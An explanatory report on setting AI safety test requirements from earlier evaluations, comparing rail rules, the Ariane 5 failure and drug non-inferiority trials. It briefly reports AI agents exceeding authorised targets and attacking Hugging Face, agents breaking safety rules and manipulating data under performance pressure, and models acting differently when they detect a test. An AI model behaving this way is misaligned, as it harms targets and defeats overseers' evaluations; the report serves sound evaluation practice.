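# Using earlier evaluations as reference points for AI safety test requirements

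## What a reference point is and what it can decide

An AI safety evaluation tests how often a system does something harmful, or whether it could do something dangerous for a user who wanted it to. People who run such a test, or act on its results, have to decide what the system must show to pass. Most start from an earlier result for the same system, the version it replaces, or a similar system in the same field. That result, or the system that produced it, becomes the reference point. They use it to set a safety test requirement, which may be a pass mark, a range of tests, a number of runs, or a set of test conditions. Railway engineers and drug regulators worked this way long before chatbots existed.

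Suppose a developer has to decide whether to release a new chatbot. It gave harmful answers to 2.6% of the test prompts, compared with 2.0% for the version now in service. These two percentages do not establish that the new model is less safe and should wait, although that may be true. They establish even less about whether either model is safe enough.

The 2.0% describes how the old model behaved. Unless someone worked out that 2.0% was tolerable, comparing the new model's rate with it doesn't prove that the new model is safe or dangerous. Neither figure measures the rate of harm in the world, because testers choose prompts that are likely to draw out bad answers, ordinary users mostly ask about other things, and a slur and a workable recipe for a poison each count once. The difference may also be due to chance, since on 1,000 prompts per model it is 26 bad answers against 20.

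Even a real gap can hide very different changes. The new model might fail on the same 20 prompts as the old one and on six more, or it might handle all 20 correctly and fail on 26 others. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running language models safely once they are in service, proposes counting the changes directly:

$$D = \frac{\text{requests on which the two versions chose different outcomes}}{\text{all requests in the test set}}$$

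An outcome here is the type of response, such as answering, abstaining or passing the request to a human. The tester uses the same set of requests for every update. With "harmful" and "harmless" as the outcomes, $D$ is 0.6% in the first case and 4.6% in the second, although both cases have the same pair of headline rates. A high $D$ is not in itself a failure, since an update may change answers for the better, but the tester can read the requests whose outcomes changed.

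*V³AST-Bench* (2026), a safety test for coding agents, reports one comparison in roughly this form. Across four runs each, the older of two Qwen models was compromised at least once on 310 combinations of task and harness where the newer one was never compromised. The reverse happened on only five combinations.

### Four uses of an earlier result

The most familiar use of a reference point is to set the pass mark. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, calls this "relative capability assessment". A developer can argue that a new model is acceptable because it is less capable than a model already judged safe without safeguards, or because it is about as capable as a model that was made safe by particular safeguards and will carry the same ones. The second argument also requires the safeguards to work on the new model. *What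 Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) adds that experts should agree on the threshold while they design the test, because disagreement about it is far more damaging once the results are in.

Developers can also use an earlier result to decide how much testing a new system needs, rather than whether it passes. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a modest gain over the last model may need no deep investigation if both are far from any level of concern, because even a large measurement error would not put the new one near it. Close to that level, a small gain on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could be a meaningful step towards danger. Many developers therefore set in advance an amount of improvement, or a length of time, that triggers fuller tests regardless of how close the model appears to be to that level. Earlier results don't cover new kinds of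 ability. If the new model can operate a computer and the last one could not, it may need separate tests for that ability, even if it scores lower on the old tests.

A tester can use the earlier failure rate as a rough estimate of what to expect, then work out how many prompts the test needs with a standard power calculation. At the usual 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 2.0% and 2.6% requires about 9,800 prompts per model, while detecting the same proportional gap between 40% and 52% requires only about 270 per model. NIST, the US standards institute, has proposed statistical models that in many cases quantify the uncertainty of benchmark scores more precisely than current techniques, and has tried them on 22 language models.

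Last, an earlier system can serve as a check on the test. After OpenAI's agents attacked the model-hosting site Hugging Face in July 2026, the company built an evaluation to test whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the new model did so in 0% of cases and that its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 48% when run without production safeguards. Astra's 0% would be hard to interpret alone, because a test too weak to provoke the behaviour would give the same result, but Sol's 48% shows that this test can provoke it. This doesn't establish that Astra is better by that much, and the comparison is valid only if Astra also ran without the safeguards.

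All four uses depend on which system supplies the earlier result. If the same system is tested again, any difference comes from the test or from chance, so repeats are good for checking a test but useless for showing progress. A successor has the same developer as the old version and often the same purpose, and the developer can usually run both side by side. For a different system in the same field, much of the information needed for a comparison is unavailable. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company can rarely measure a rival's model accurately or be confident about how well the rival has protected it.

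Comparing a model with its predecessor can lead to the opposite conclusion from comparing it with its rivals. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put AI agents into 40 scenarios where a performance target conflicts with an ethical or safety rule, and counted the runs in which they broke the rule. GPT-5.5 broke it in 21.2% of runs, the third-lowest rate among twelve current models, but more than three times the 6.3% rate of its predecessor, GPT-5.1. Across nine pairs of predecessor and successor models, the rate fell in five and rose in four, though only the increases for GPT and Grok were clearly larger than sampling noise.

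### Relative and absolute requirements

A relative requirement has the form "no worse than X". An absolute requirement sets a level of harm that the system must stay below, regardless of how other systems perform. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) cites absolute limits from two older fields. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. AI has had few such limits. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) found that the companies building the most advanced models did not seem to set limits on the likelihood and severity of harm, and that any thresholds they had described what a model can do.

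The reason is mostly that nobody can calculate the absolute figure. Williams and colleagues note that catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little data to work from. Ordinary errors can be just as hard to count. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *MARIA*, a method for comparing an AI system with the process it would replace, distinguish four obstacles. The right answer may be unknowable (what would a defendant have done on bail, had the court not detained him?), it may emerge only years later, it may cost too much expert time to establish, or an organisation may prefer not to collect it. They propose estimating the difference instead, known as marginal risk:

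$$\Delta R = R_{\text{new}} - R_{\text{baseline}}$$

Subtracting one model's result from another's removes a measurement error only if the error is the same for both. If the chatbot test detects half of each model's harmful behaviour, the true rates are 5.2% for the new model and 4.0% for the old one, so the measured rates are too low but the ranking is correct. If the test detects all of the new model's harmful behaviour but only half of the old one's, the true rates are 2.6% and 4.0%, and the new model is safer even though it scored worse. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside testers from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments, warns that models may behave differently when something in the input suggests a test. Errors like this could therefore occur in practice, because two versions of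 a model may not recognise tests equally often.

A relative requirement also inherits whatever was wrong with X. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people accept existing systems because they have caused no major failure or because nothing better exists, and rarely measure the inconsistency and bias in them. Their own method assumes that the baseline is tolerable and does not test that assumption. If 2.0% was too high for the old chatbot, a requirement of "no worse than 2.0%" will pass successors that are also too harmful. If the predecessor was unusually safe, an acceptable successor might fail. Even a perfect score does not establish that a system is safe enough in absolute terms. Claude Opus 4.7 broke no rule in any of its 80 runs in the agent benchmark described above, but those runs cover just 40 scenarios, so the upper 95% bound on its failure rate across scenarios is still 8.81%.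 A chain of "no worse than" judgements therefore needs to include a system that somebody found acceptable on other grounds.

It also needs a rule for what X will be next year. A fixed reference stays the same over many versions, while a rolling reference changes to each newly accepted version. If the developer releases the 2.6% chatbot, a rolling reference moves to 2.6% and a fixed one stays at 2.0%. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI systems, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most risk-enabling models already available. Developers are inconsistent in their policies about which they mean. With a moving baseline, every model can look incrementally safe while the total risk climbs, a loss of safety called drift. A fixed reference avoids this, but somebody has to keep the old system, or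 its results, usable under new tests, and a test on which top models all score near 100% no longer separates them.

### What has to match

Every use so far presumes that the old and new results measure the same thing. They can fail to do so even for one model on one day. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that an AI must work out without instructions; it measures ability, not safety, but the lesson carries over. In September 2026 its makers tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra through two harnesses, a harness being the software, tools and settings through which a model is run. With the Standard harness, the same for every provider, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. The best scores in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* were 62.7% and 99.9%. Those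 two came from different reasoning settings, but the gap hardly depends on that:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort is part of elicitation, which means getting a model to show its full ability. Changing the reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by about three with the Provider Adapter. An estimate of its effect based on one harness would therefore be badly wrong for the other.

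TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts how this mix-up soon happened in public. The comparison that spread was Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness Astra scored 62.7%, which was still a large improvement. Sol's own score had already been shown to depend on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness, which discarded the model's reasoning after each move and dropped the oldest messages from long games, and 38.3% with both problems fixed.

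ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness to use. ARC Prize wants a minimal, neutral interface for comparing models, while OpenAI, whose scores gain from the change, recommends the settings its products use. The International Network's approach is sensible. Scoring should always be the same for both systems, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to learn what each model can do at its best. That is usually the aim when testing for dangerous abilities, because a determined misuser will not stick to a neutral interface. It also matters which model is poorly elicited. If the rule is that the new model must be no more capable than its predecessor, poor elicitation of the new model produces a false pass, and poor elicitation of the old one produces a false alarm.

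Before an earlier result can set a requirement, then, the following have to match, or the tester has to know what the difference does:

- The system version. Providers can serve the same model with different context lengths or numerical precision, and so with materially different abilities. The International Network advises comparing a small trial run with published scores to catch this.
- The harness, including which tools the model has and what it can remember between steps.
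- The elicitation: prompts, reasoning effort, number of attempts, and the care taken to tell a model that cannot do a task from one that declines it.
- The tasks. In the agent benchmark, the same models manipulated data in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission and misbehaved in 4.5% when preparing a grant renewal, though the two jobs called for nearly identical actions.
- The scoring. *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (2026), a study of Google's Gemma models, had a larger automated judge review 46 answers that a smaller one had labelled harmful, and it agreed on 34. A second judge that threw out labels at that rate, and added none of its own, would bring the new chatbot from 2.6% to 1.9%, just under its predecessor.
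- The conditions of use, such as whether safeguards are on, who the users are and what they ask for.

Few old results have all of this on record. The International Network asks testers to keep full logs and record the model version, provider, code version and settings, because later readers may be unable to interpret or repeat a run without them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which sought comments on a draft standard of practice until March 2026, says consistent practices of this sort are "only beginning to emerge". The safest course is often to rerun the old system alongside the new one, under the new conditions.

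## Railway rules for a reference system, applied to the Ariane 5 failure

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out when an older railway system may serve as a reference point and what follows if it does. It applies to companies that change a railway, whether they fit new equipment, alter how trains run or reorganise maintenance. The regulation doesn't cover rockets, and it came 17 years after the Ariane 5 launcher broke up on its first flight. But the launcher's engineers had reused equipment with a good record on an older rocket, so the accident is a useful test of the railway conditions.

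### How a change leads to a safety requirement

The company making the change first decides whether it affects safety. If it does, and no national rule determines whether the change is significant, the company judges this using six criteria: the worst credible result of a failure, the novelty of the change, its complexity, how hard it would be to monitor, how hard it would be to undo, and what it adds to other recent changes. If the change is not significant, the company only has to document why.

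A significant change needs a full risk assessment. The company defines the system, including its purpose, boundaries and surroundings, and the assumptions that limit the assessment. It then lists all reasonably foreseeable hazards and shows that the risks are acceptable. The measures it selects to control those risks become the safety requirements, and it must show that the system meets them. An independent assessment body checks the process and the results.

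There are three ways to show that a risk is acceptable:

- Codes of practice. The company follows written rules that the railway industry widely recognises and that are relevant to the hazard.
- Comparison with a reference system. The company shows that a similar system already controls the hazard well enough.
- Explicit risk estimation. The company estimates how often the hazard would lead to harm and how bad the harm would be, in numbers or in words, and compares the result with criteria from EU or national law.

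The company chooses the method, and the assessment body must not impose one. The company can use different methods for different hazards, but it must use explicit estimation for any hazard the other two methods do not cover.

The only amendment listed in the consolidated text, from 2015, added definitions such as "highly improbable", which means a failure rate of at most one in a billion per operating hour. These definitions belong to a set of design targets that, according to the European Union Agency for Railways' *Common Safety Method for Risk Evaluation & Assessment*, should help countries recognise each other's technical systems. The law therefore contains absolute requirements as well as relative ones. But a company that has already shown a risk to be acceptable by comparison with a suitable reference system does not also have to estimate it in absolute terms.

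### The four conditions for a reference system

A reference system is one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level", against which a company can judge the risks of a new system. Point 2.4.2 of Annex I sets four conditions:

- Its use has already proven that its safety level is acceptable, and it would still qualify for approval in the country that is introducing the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
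- It operates under similar operational conditions.
- It operates under similar environmental conditions.

The words "still qualify for approval" stop a company from inheriting an old system's faults. A signalling system might have won approval decades ago under weaker rules and run ever since without an accident. If it would fail an approval process today, it can't be a reference. The comparison is therefore tied to a standard outside the two systems. "Similar" has no such anchor. The regulation doesn't define it, so the company has to argue the point and the assessment body has to judge the argument. (The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a comparable similarity test, which a later section covers.)

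If all four conditions hold, the risks from the hazards the reference system covers count as acceptable. The company can take its safety requirements for those hazards from the reference system's safety analyses or from an evaluation of that system's safety records. Suppose a railway wants to fit new trains with the same door locks as an older fleet, whose safety analysis required the locks to engage before a train could move. The new trains must meet the same requirement, but the railway doesn't have to recalculate how often passengers would fall from a moving train without it.

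The list of hazards can also be much shorter. Under point 2.2.6, the company need only check that the reference is relevant and identify where the new system deviates from it. The earlier analysis covers what the two systems share, so new hazards should come from the differences. This is reasonable as long as the list of differences is complete and somebody considers how each difference affects the parts that stay the same.

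Suppose the new trains have wider doors. For a deviation like this, point 2.4.4 requires the company to show that the new system is at least as safe as the reference, by using another reference system, a code of practice or explicit risk estimation. If it can't, point 2.4.5 requires extra safety measures for the deviation, which the company must find through a code of practice or explicit risk estimation, not another reference system. The rest of the comparison remains valid, so the company would not have to reanalyse hazards unrelated to door width.

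The regulation has no rule for when a difference is too large for the older system to be a valid reference. If the new trains will run in a much colder region, the railway could treat the cold as a deviation or conclude that the new system does not meet the environmental condition. It has to analyse the effect of cold on the locks in both cases, but failing the condition rules out the whole comparison. The regulation also requires "at least the same safety level" without setting a margin or a standard of statistical proof, both of which drug regulators have had to work out.

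### Small changes and earlier approvals

A company could avoid full assessments by splitting a large change into small ones, or by making small changes for years. Article 4(2)(f) is meant to prevent this with a criterion called additionality. When a company judges whether a change is significant, it must also count all recent safety-related changes to the same system that it did not judge significant at the time. The European Commission explains in the preamble that the count goes back to the last full assessment or to the regulation's entry into force, whichever is later.

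This would matter to the chatbot developer in the previous section if the rise in harmful answers from 2.0% to 2.6% had come in three updates of 0.2 percentage points each. The developer might reasonably consider each update too small for a full assessment. But additionality would require it to judge the third update as a total rise of 0.6 points.

Additionality only partly protects against drift. It determines when a company must do a full assessment but not what result is good enough, and the count of changes restarts after each full assessment. From then on, protection against drift depends on the requirement to be at least as safe as the reference, and on the reference still being good enough for approval. Additionality also depends on someone having recorded the earlier changes. The regulation applies similar reasoning to individual hazards. A company can set aside a hazard if its risk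 is so small that further measures would be unreasonable, but the combined risk of all the hazards it sets aside must stay below a defined proportion of the total risk.

Article 15(5) covers a system that has already passed the full process and is being assessed again, perhaps in another country. The new assessment body cannot reopen the earlier safety report if it has been demonstrated that the system will operate under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions, and that the earlier assessors applied equivalent criteria for accepting risk. These conditions must be the "same", whereas a reference system only has to be "similar". The stricter requirement makes sense because under mutual recognition a company takes over the earlier verdict, and nobody repeats the analysis behind it. A company that uses a reference system still has to show that its own system meets the borrowed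 requirements and analyse any deviations.

### How railways have used the rules

Jovicic (2018), in *Report on the Return of EXperience (REX)*, reviewed the method for the EU Agency for Railways. The Agency consulted 115 safety authorities, certification bodies and assessment bodies, and 38 took part. They reported that railway companies prefer codes of practice and, to some extent, reference systems, because explicit risk estimation takes the most expertise and costs the most. Companies therefore often choose comparison because it is cheaper, which is a reason to look closely at whether they check the conditions.

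Jovicic found that companies frequently forget to verify that the reference system is proven in use and would still qualify for approval. This is the only condition that links the comparison to an outside standard. System definitions were usually incomplete, and often left out environmental limits and the assumptions of the assessment. Without that information, an assessor can't tell whether two systems work under similar conditions.

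Most changes never reach this stage, because companies classed only 2% to 5% of them as significant. Jovicic concluded that companies were misusing the concept to avoid the formal process and the independent assessor. Their justifications were usually "very poor or non-existent", and different people in the same company could reach different decisions about the same change. This is better evidence of misuse than the low percentage, since most changes to a railway may really be minor. Many companies also assumed that documenting the decision was all they had to do. SaRS's *10 years of experience from using the CSMRA* (2021), a set of answers to questions from railway webinars, makes clear that they must identify and control the risks of every safety-related change, significant or not. Poor records also undermine additionality, because a company can't add up changes that it never described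 properly.

The Agency nevertheless concluded that the method was effective and needed no urgent revision. It blamed the problems on inexperience and pointed to good results at companies that understood the method. It estimated that these companies made up at most 10% to 15% of train operators, infrastructure managers and maintenance companies. Good results in such a small and unusually capable group show that the method can work, but they are weak evidence of how well it protects passengers elsewhere.

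The rules have changed little since. In *Preparatory steps towards a CSM Review*, written for the same agency, Michiels and Spanhoff (2025) found that the sector "still struggles" to apply the risk-based approach. They proposed clearer wording but no change to the process in Annex I, which contains the four conditions. EIM also called for a process that is easier to apply in its *Sector letter to DG MOVE on ERA CSM Review Vision Document* (2025). According to the Swedish transport agency Transportstyrelsen's *Rapport från möte nr 109 i kommittén för driftskompatibilitet och säkerhet* (2026), the Commission presented a draft review mandate to the member states on 24 June 2026. The draft calls for clarification and simplification and leaves the details to the Agency's later work.

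### How Ariane 5 was lost

Ariane 5 first flew on 4 June 1996, as Flight 501. About 40 seconds after the start of the flight sequence, at an altitude of about 3,700 metres, it veered off course, broke up and exploded. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the report of the independent Inquiry Board, traced the loss to the inertial reference system. This unit measures the rocket's orientation and movement and sends the data to the main computer, which steers the rocket. Ariane 5 carried two, one active and one on standby. Their design, particularly the software, was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

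The failure happened in five steps:

1. Part of the unit's software aligns its sensors before launch. This function kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off, although its results mean nothing once the rocket is moving.
2. The function calculated a value related to the rocket's horizontal velocity and converted it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't go above 32,767. On Ariane 5 the value was too large, and the conversion produced an error.
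3. The error shut down the standby unit. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, with identical software, shut down for the same reason.
4. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles as far as they would go, to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. Aerodynamic forces tore the launcher apart, and this triggered its self-destruct system.

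Ariane 5 did not need the alignment function after lift-off. On earlier versions of Ariane, the function let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in the last few seconds, without waiting at least 45 minutes for a normal alignment. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5's different launch sequence made the feature useless, but the engineers kept it so that Ariane 4 and Ariane 5 would have common software. The Board presumed that the engineers thought it unwise to change software that worked well on Ariane 4. The error happened about ten seconds before the function would have stopped by itself.

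The engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this type of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, including the one that failed, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed the three were either physically limited or had a large margin of safety. The horizontal value did stay within the limit on Ariane 4, but Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The Board says only that the value is related to velocity. If the two were proportional, a peak of about 6,550 on Ariane 4, a fifth of the limit, would have reached the limit on Ariane 5.

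### Applying the four conditions

If the Ariane 4 unit is the reference system and the Ariane 5 unit is the new one, the conditions come out as follows:

| Condition | Result for Ariane 5 |
|---|---|
| Proven in use and still approvable | Met, as far as anyone knew. The unit was in service on Ariane 4 and had never failed in this way. |
| Similar functions and interfaces | Mostly met. Both units did the same job, but Ariane 5 had no use for alignment after lift-off. |
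| Similar operational conditions | Not met. The launch sequence was different, and horizontal velocity built up five times as fast. |
| Similar environmental conditions | Not a problem. Tests had covered all environmental factors, at levels beyond those expected on Ariane 5. |

Ariane 5 did not meet the operational condition because its flight path was different. Even if the new path were treated as only a deviation, with Ariane 4 still a valid reference for everything else, the engineers would have needed to show, without relying on Ariane 4's record, that the unit was at least as safe on the new path. The obvious way was to repeat their analysis of the seven variables with Ariane 5's planned trajectory. The Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to analyse the unprotected variables. The project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's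 specification.

The regulation allows a company to derive requirements from the reference system's safety records or from its safety analyses, and for Ariane 4 the two would have produced different requirements. The records showed that the unit had worked, but not how close the horizontal value had come to its limit, so at best they supported a general requirement that the new unit should work as well as the old one. The analysis depended on the assumption that the value would stay within 16 bits while the alignment function was running, which engineers could have tested for Ariane 5. But they had not written the justification into the source code, and the Board found that the volume of documentation hid the decision from outside reviewers.

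Having two units did not help because both ran the same software, so a design error made both fail on the same input. The designers had planned for random hardware faults, where it makes sense to stop the broken unit and switch to the healthy one.

### The tests that would have found the error

Engineers could have done the simplest test on the ground with the unit alone, by feeding it simulated acceleration signals that matched Ariane 5's predicted flight while a turntable reproduced the rocket's rotation. The Board concluded that this would have exposed the failure. Neither the supplier nor the people who accepted the unit ran the test, mainly because the specification did not include Ariane 5's trajectory.

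There was another opportunity in the simulations of the whole flight. Engineers ran a large number of these, including the normal trajectory and degraded versions of it, but they used software models in place of the two inertial units. The original plan was to include the real ones. The project reversed that decision in 1992, for four reasons:

- The units should count as fully qualified already.
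- The electronics for the test signals weren't precise enough to check the navigation software.
- Real equipment, unlike a model, couldn't simulate failures.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the simulation in steps of 6, which made them harder to connect.

The Board accepted that these arguments were technically valid but thought the decision was wrong. A simulation of the whole system is supposed to show that the equipment works in this application, so it would have been better to sacrifice some precision and include the real units. Analysis and computer simulation could have demonstrated the precision separately. The Board saw "a definite risk" in assuming that separate qualification, or previous use on Ariane 4, had validated critical equipment. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software on a computer with the actual flight data, and the software failed the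 same way it had in flight.

Under the railway rules, treating the units as fully qualified would have counted as mutual recognition, because the project relied on an earlier verdict without repeating the work. The project would have had to show that the operational conditions were the same, but they were different.

It is less certain that the railway rules would have prevented the accident. The engineers knew that the two rockets flew differently, but they missed how this would affect a function that served no purpose in flight. The shortened hazard identification in point 2.2.6 could have made this effect easier to miss. An engineer who compared the two inertial units would have found hardly any deviations, because the important difference was in the rockets. The comparison has to include how each system will operate as well as how it is built, information that Jovicic often found missing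 from railway assessments.

Several of the Board's recommendations deal with this gap, such as putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and checking the code's hidden assumptions against the restrictions on the equipment's use. The Board also argued that the specification of every mission-critical device should state its operating limits. The Ariane 4 unit's specification would then have stated the largest horizontal value the unit could handle, which the Ariane 5 team could have compared with its own flight plan.

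## Drug trials: setting a margin from earlier trials

No trial can prove that two drugs are equally good, because the real difference might be too small for the trial to detect. Drug regulators therefore accept a weaker claim than the railway regulation does: that the new drug is not worse than an existing one by more than a set amount, called the margin. A trial designed to show this is called a non-inferiority trial.

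Companies usually run a non-inferiority trial for ethical reasons. If an existing drug already prevents deaths, doctors can't give half the patients a placebo. They give those patients the existing drug, called the active control, and the company has to infer that the new drug would have beaten a placebo.

The method is set out in FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator. If C is the effect of the control, T the effect of the new drug and M the margin, the trial has to decide between two hypotheses:

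$$H_0: C - T \ge M \qquad\qquad H_1: C - T < M$$

The starting assumption, $H_0$, is that the new drug is worse by at least M. The company rules this out if the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for C − T is below M. A drug that is worse by exactly M then has a 2.5% chance of passing.

Testing against a margin differs from testing for a significant difference. The chatbot in the first section gave 26 bad answers in 1,000, against 20 for its predecessor. The gap is 0.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.7 to 1.9. This difference is not statistically significant, because the interval includes zero. But with a margin of 1 point, the chatbot fails, because it could be as much as 1.9 points worse. A developer who treated "no significant difference" as a pass would release it, and a smaller test would make that pass even easier to get.

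### How FDA derives the margin

The FDA uses two margins. M1 is the entire effect that the company assumes the control drug has in the new trial. If the new drug's effect is smaller than the control drug's by less than M1, the new drug is better than no treatment. M2 is the largest loss of effect that doctors would accept, and it cannot exceed M1.

FDA's example is reteplase, which dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. The control was an older drug, streptokinase. In the pooled placebo-controlled trials, streptokinase reduced the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and the lower end of the 95% interval was 2.1. FDA's evaluation used the lower figure as M1. Its clinical judgement was that a new drug of this type must not lose more than half of the benefit:

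$$M_1 = 2.1 \text{ points} \qquad\qquad M_2 = 0.5 \times 2.1 = 1.05 \text{ points}$$

Half of the best estimate would have been 1.3 points. The lower figure protects patients if the earlier trials overstated the benefit by chance. The reteplase trial ruled out an increase of 1.05 points in the death rate, using a one-sided 95% limit, and the FDA approved the drug. An increase of that size would mean about one extra death for every 95 patients, so passing the test showed that reteplase worked, but not that it worked as well as streptokinase.

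This fixed-margin method takes the cautious end of two intervals, one from the old trials and one from the new trial. The alternative, called the synthesis method, combines both uncertainties in a single interval. If the standard errors are $SE_H$ for the historical trials and $SE_N$ for the new one, the two methods in effect use:

$$SE_{\text{fixed}} = SE_H + SE_N \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{synthesis}} = \sqrt{SE_H^2 + SE_N^2}$$

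The first is always larger. The FDA considers this extra caution useful for M1, where a mistake could mean approving a drug that has no effect, and is more open to the synthesis method for M2.

The AI version of M1 would be the whole effect of a model's safety measures. Suppose a chatbot gives harmful answers to 30% of test prompts without safety training and 2% with it. The training lowers the failure rate by 28 percentage points, and a rule that allowed a successor model to lose half of that reduction would permit a failure rate of 16%. M1 therefore puts almost no limit on the margin, and someone has to decide directly how many extra failures are tolerable.

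The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025), open for comment until May 2026, covers comparisons of safety, which FDA says its own guidance does not. The draft bases a safety margin on the increase in risk that would be acceptable. It also states that a large benefit over placebo doesn't make a large loss acceptable. For a chatbot that fails 2% of the time, even a margin of 1 percentage point allows 50% more failures.

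Under the European draft, a company should also admit when a trial of practical size can't exclude an important loss, instead of choosing an "arbitrary achievable margin". FDA allows a wider margin if the new drug has been shown to have an important advantage, such as fewer side effects. The European Medicines Agency doesn't accept assumed advantages as a reason for a wider margin at the planning stage, and weighs proven ones separately when it considers the drug's overall benefits and risks. The European approach seems better for AI, because nearly every new model is more useful than the last and a developer could almost always ask for a wider safety margin on those grounds.

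### The constancy assumption

M1 comes from old trials, and a new trial without a placebo group can't measure it. The company therefore has to assume that the control drug works as well in the new trial as it did in the old ones, which is called the constancy assumption. If the margin is 10 but the control's real effect in the new trial is 8, a drug with no effect could pass.

FDA compares the old and new trials on features such as the patients, their other treatments, the dose of the control drug and how investigators define and measure outcomes. In one of its examples, ACE inhibitors repeatedly reduced deaths from heart failure when doctors added them to the drugs of the time. Patients now also take beta blockers and spironolactone, and nobody knows whether ACE inhibitors have the same effect when added to those. *The ABC of non-inferiority margin setting* warns that some treatments' advantage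 over placebo has shrunk over time. Preserving half of the old effect gives some protection against this, but FDA acknowledges that the uncertainty is largely impossible to quantify.

Even if the drug hasn't changed, the trial may be unable to detect a difference. Two drugs can produce the same results because both worked or because neither did. FDA calls the ability to tell these cases apart assay sensitivity. In depression and anxiety, well-run trials often fail to distinguish an effective drug from placebo, so similar results in a non-inferiority trial may not show that the new drug works. The European Medicines Agency recommends adding a third group on placebo where ethical. In an AI test, a model known to misbehave could serve the same purpose, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in OpenAI's test for unauthorised attacks.

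Careless testing makes a non-inferiority trial easier to pass. Errors that tend to hide a drug's real benefit in an ordinary trial, to the company's disadvantage, hide a real loss in a non-inferiority trial. *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials* reports that if 10% of patients switch to the other treatment, the chance of wrongly passing an inferior drug can rise from 2.5% to as much as 8–10%. An AI test has the same problem if the judge misses half of all harmful answers. A predecessor that fails 2% of the time would score 1%, and a successor that fails 3.5% of the time would score 1.75%. The real gap of 1.5 points would be measured as 0.75, which is within a 1-point margin.

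The choice of scale also affects whether constancy is plausible. FDA notes that relative measures may be more stable than absolute differences when the underlying risk varies between trials. For example, a 1-point margin allows 50% more failures if the old chatbot's failure rate is 2%, but only 10% more if a harder set of prompts raises that rate to 10%. The tester has to decide in advance whether the margin is meant to limit the absolute or the relative increase in failures.

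### When old results replace the control group

In a drug trial, the control group still receives the old drug, and only M1 comes from earlier trials. An AI tester may have to rely on old data much more heavily, because if the provider has withdrawn the predecessor, its old results have to replace the control group.

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock listed six conditions for using past patients as controls:

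- They received the same precisely defined treatment as the new control group.
- They took part in a recent study with the same rules on who could join.
- The investigators evaluated the treatment in the same way.
- Important characteristics, such as age and severity of illness, had a similar distribution in both groups.
- The same organisation ran the earlier study, with largely the same investigators.
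- Nothing else gives a reason to expect different results.

The first four correspond to using the same model version, prompts, scoring and settings. The last two would exclude many published AI results. Two laboratories can follow the same written method but retry failed requests or handle incomplete answers differently, so a developer's own earlier runs are usually a better reference than another organisation's.

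Pocock's conditions are strict, and old data that miss one of them may still be informative. The power prior is a way to count such data at a discount. It belongs to Bayesian statistics, in which the analyst describes what is known about a quantity by a probability distribution and updates it with new data. If θ is the failure rate, $D_0$ the old data and a the discount, then:

$$\pi(\theta \mid D_0, a) \propto L(\theta \mid D_0)^{a} \, \pi_0(\theta)$$

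Here $\pi_0$ is the distribution before any data, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the old results for each possible failure rate. The analyst ignores the old data when a = 0 and counts them in full when a = 1. For 20 failures in 1,000 runs, the likelihood is proportional to $\theta^{20}(1-\theta)^{980}$. Raising this to the power a = 0.3 gives $\theta^{6}(1-\theta)^{294}$, the same as for 6 failures in 300 runs. The estimated failure rate is still 2%, but the analyst is less certain of it.

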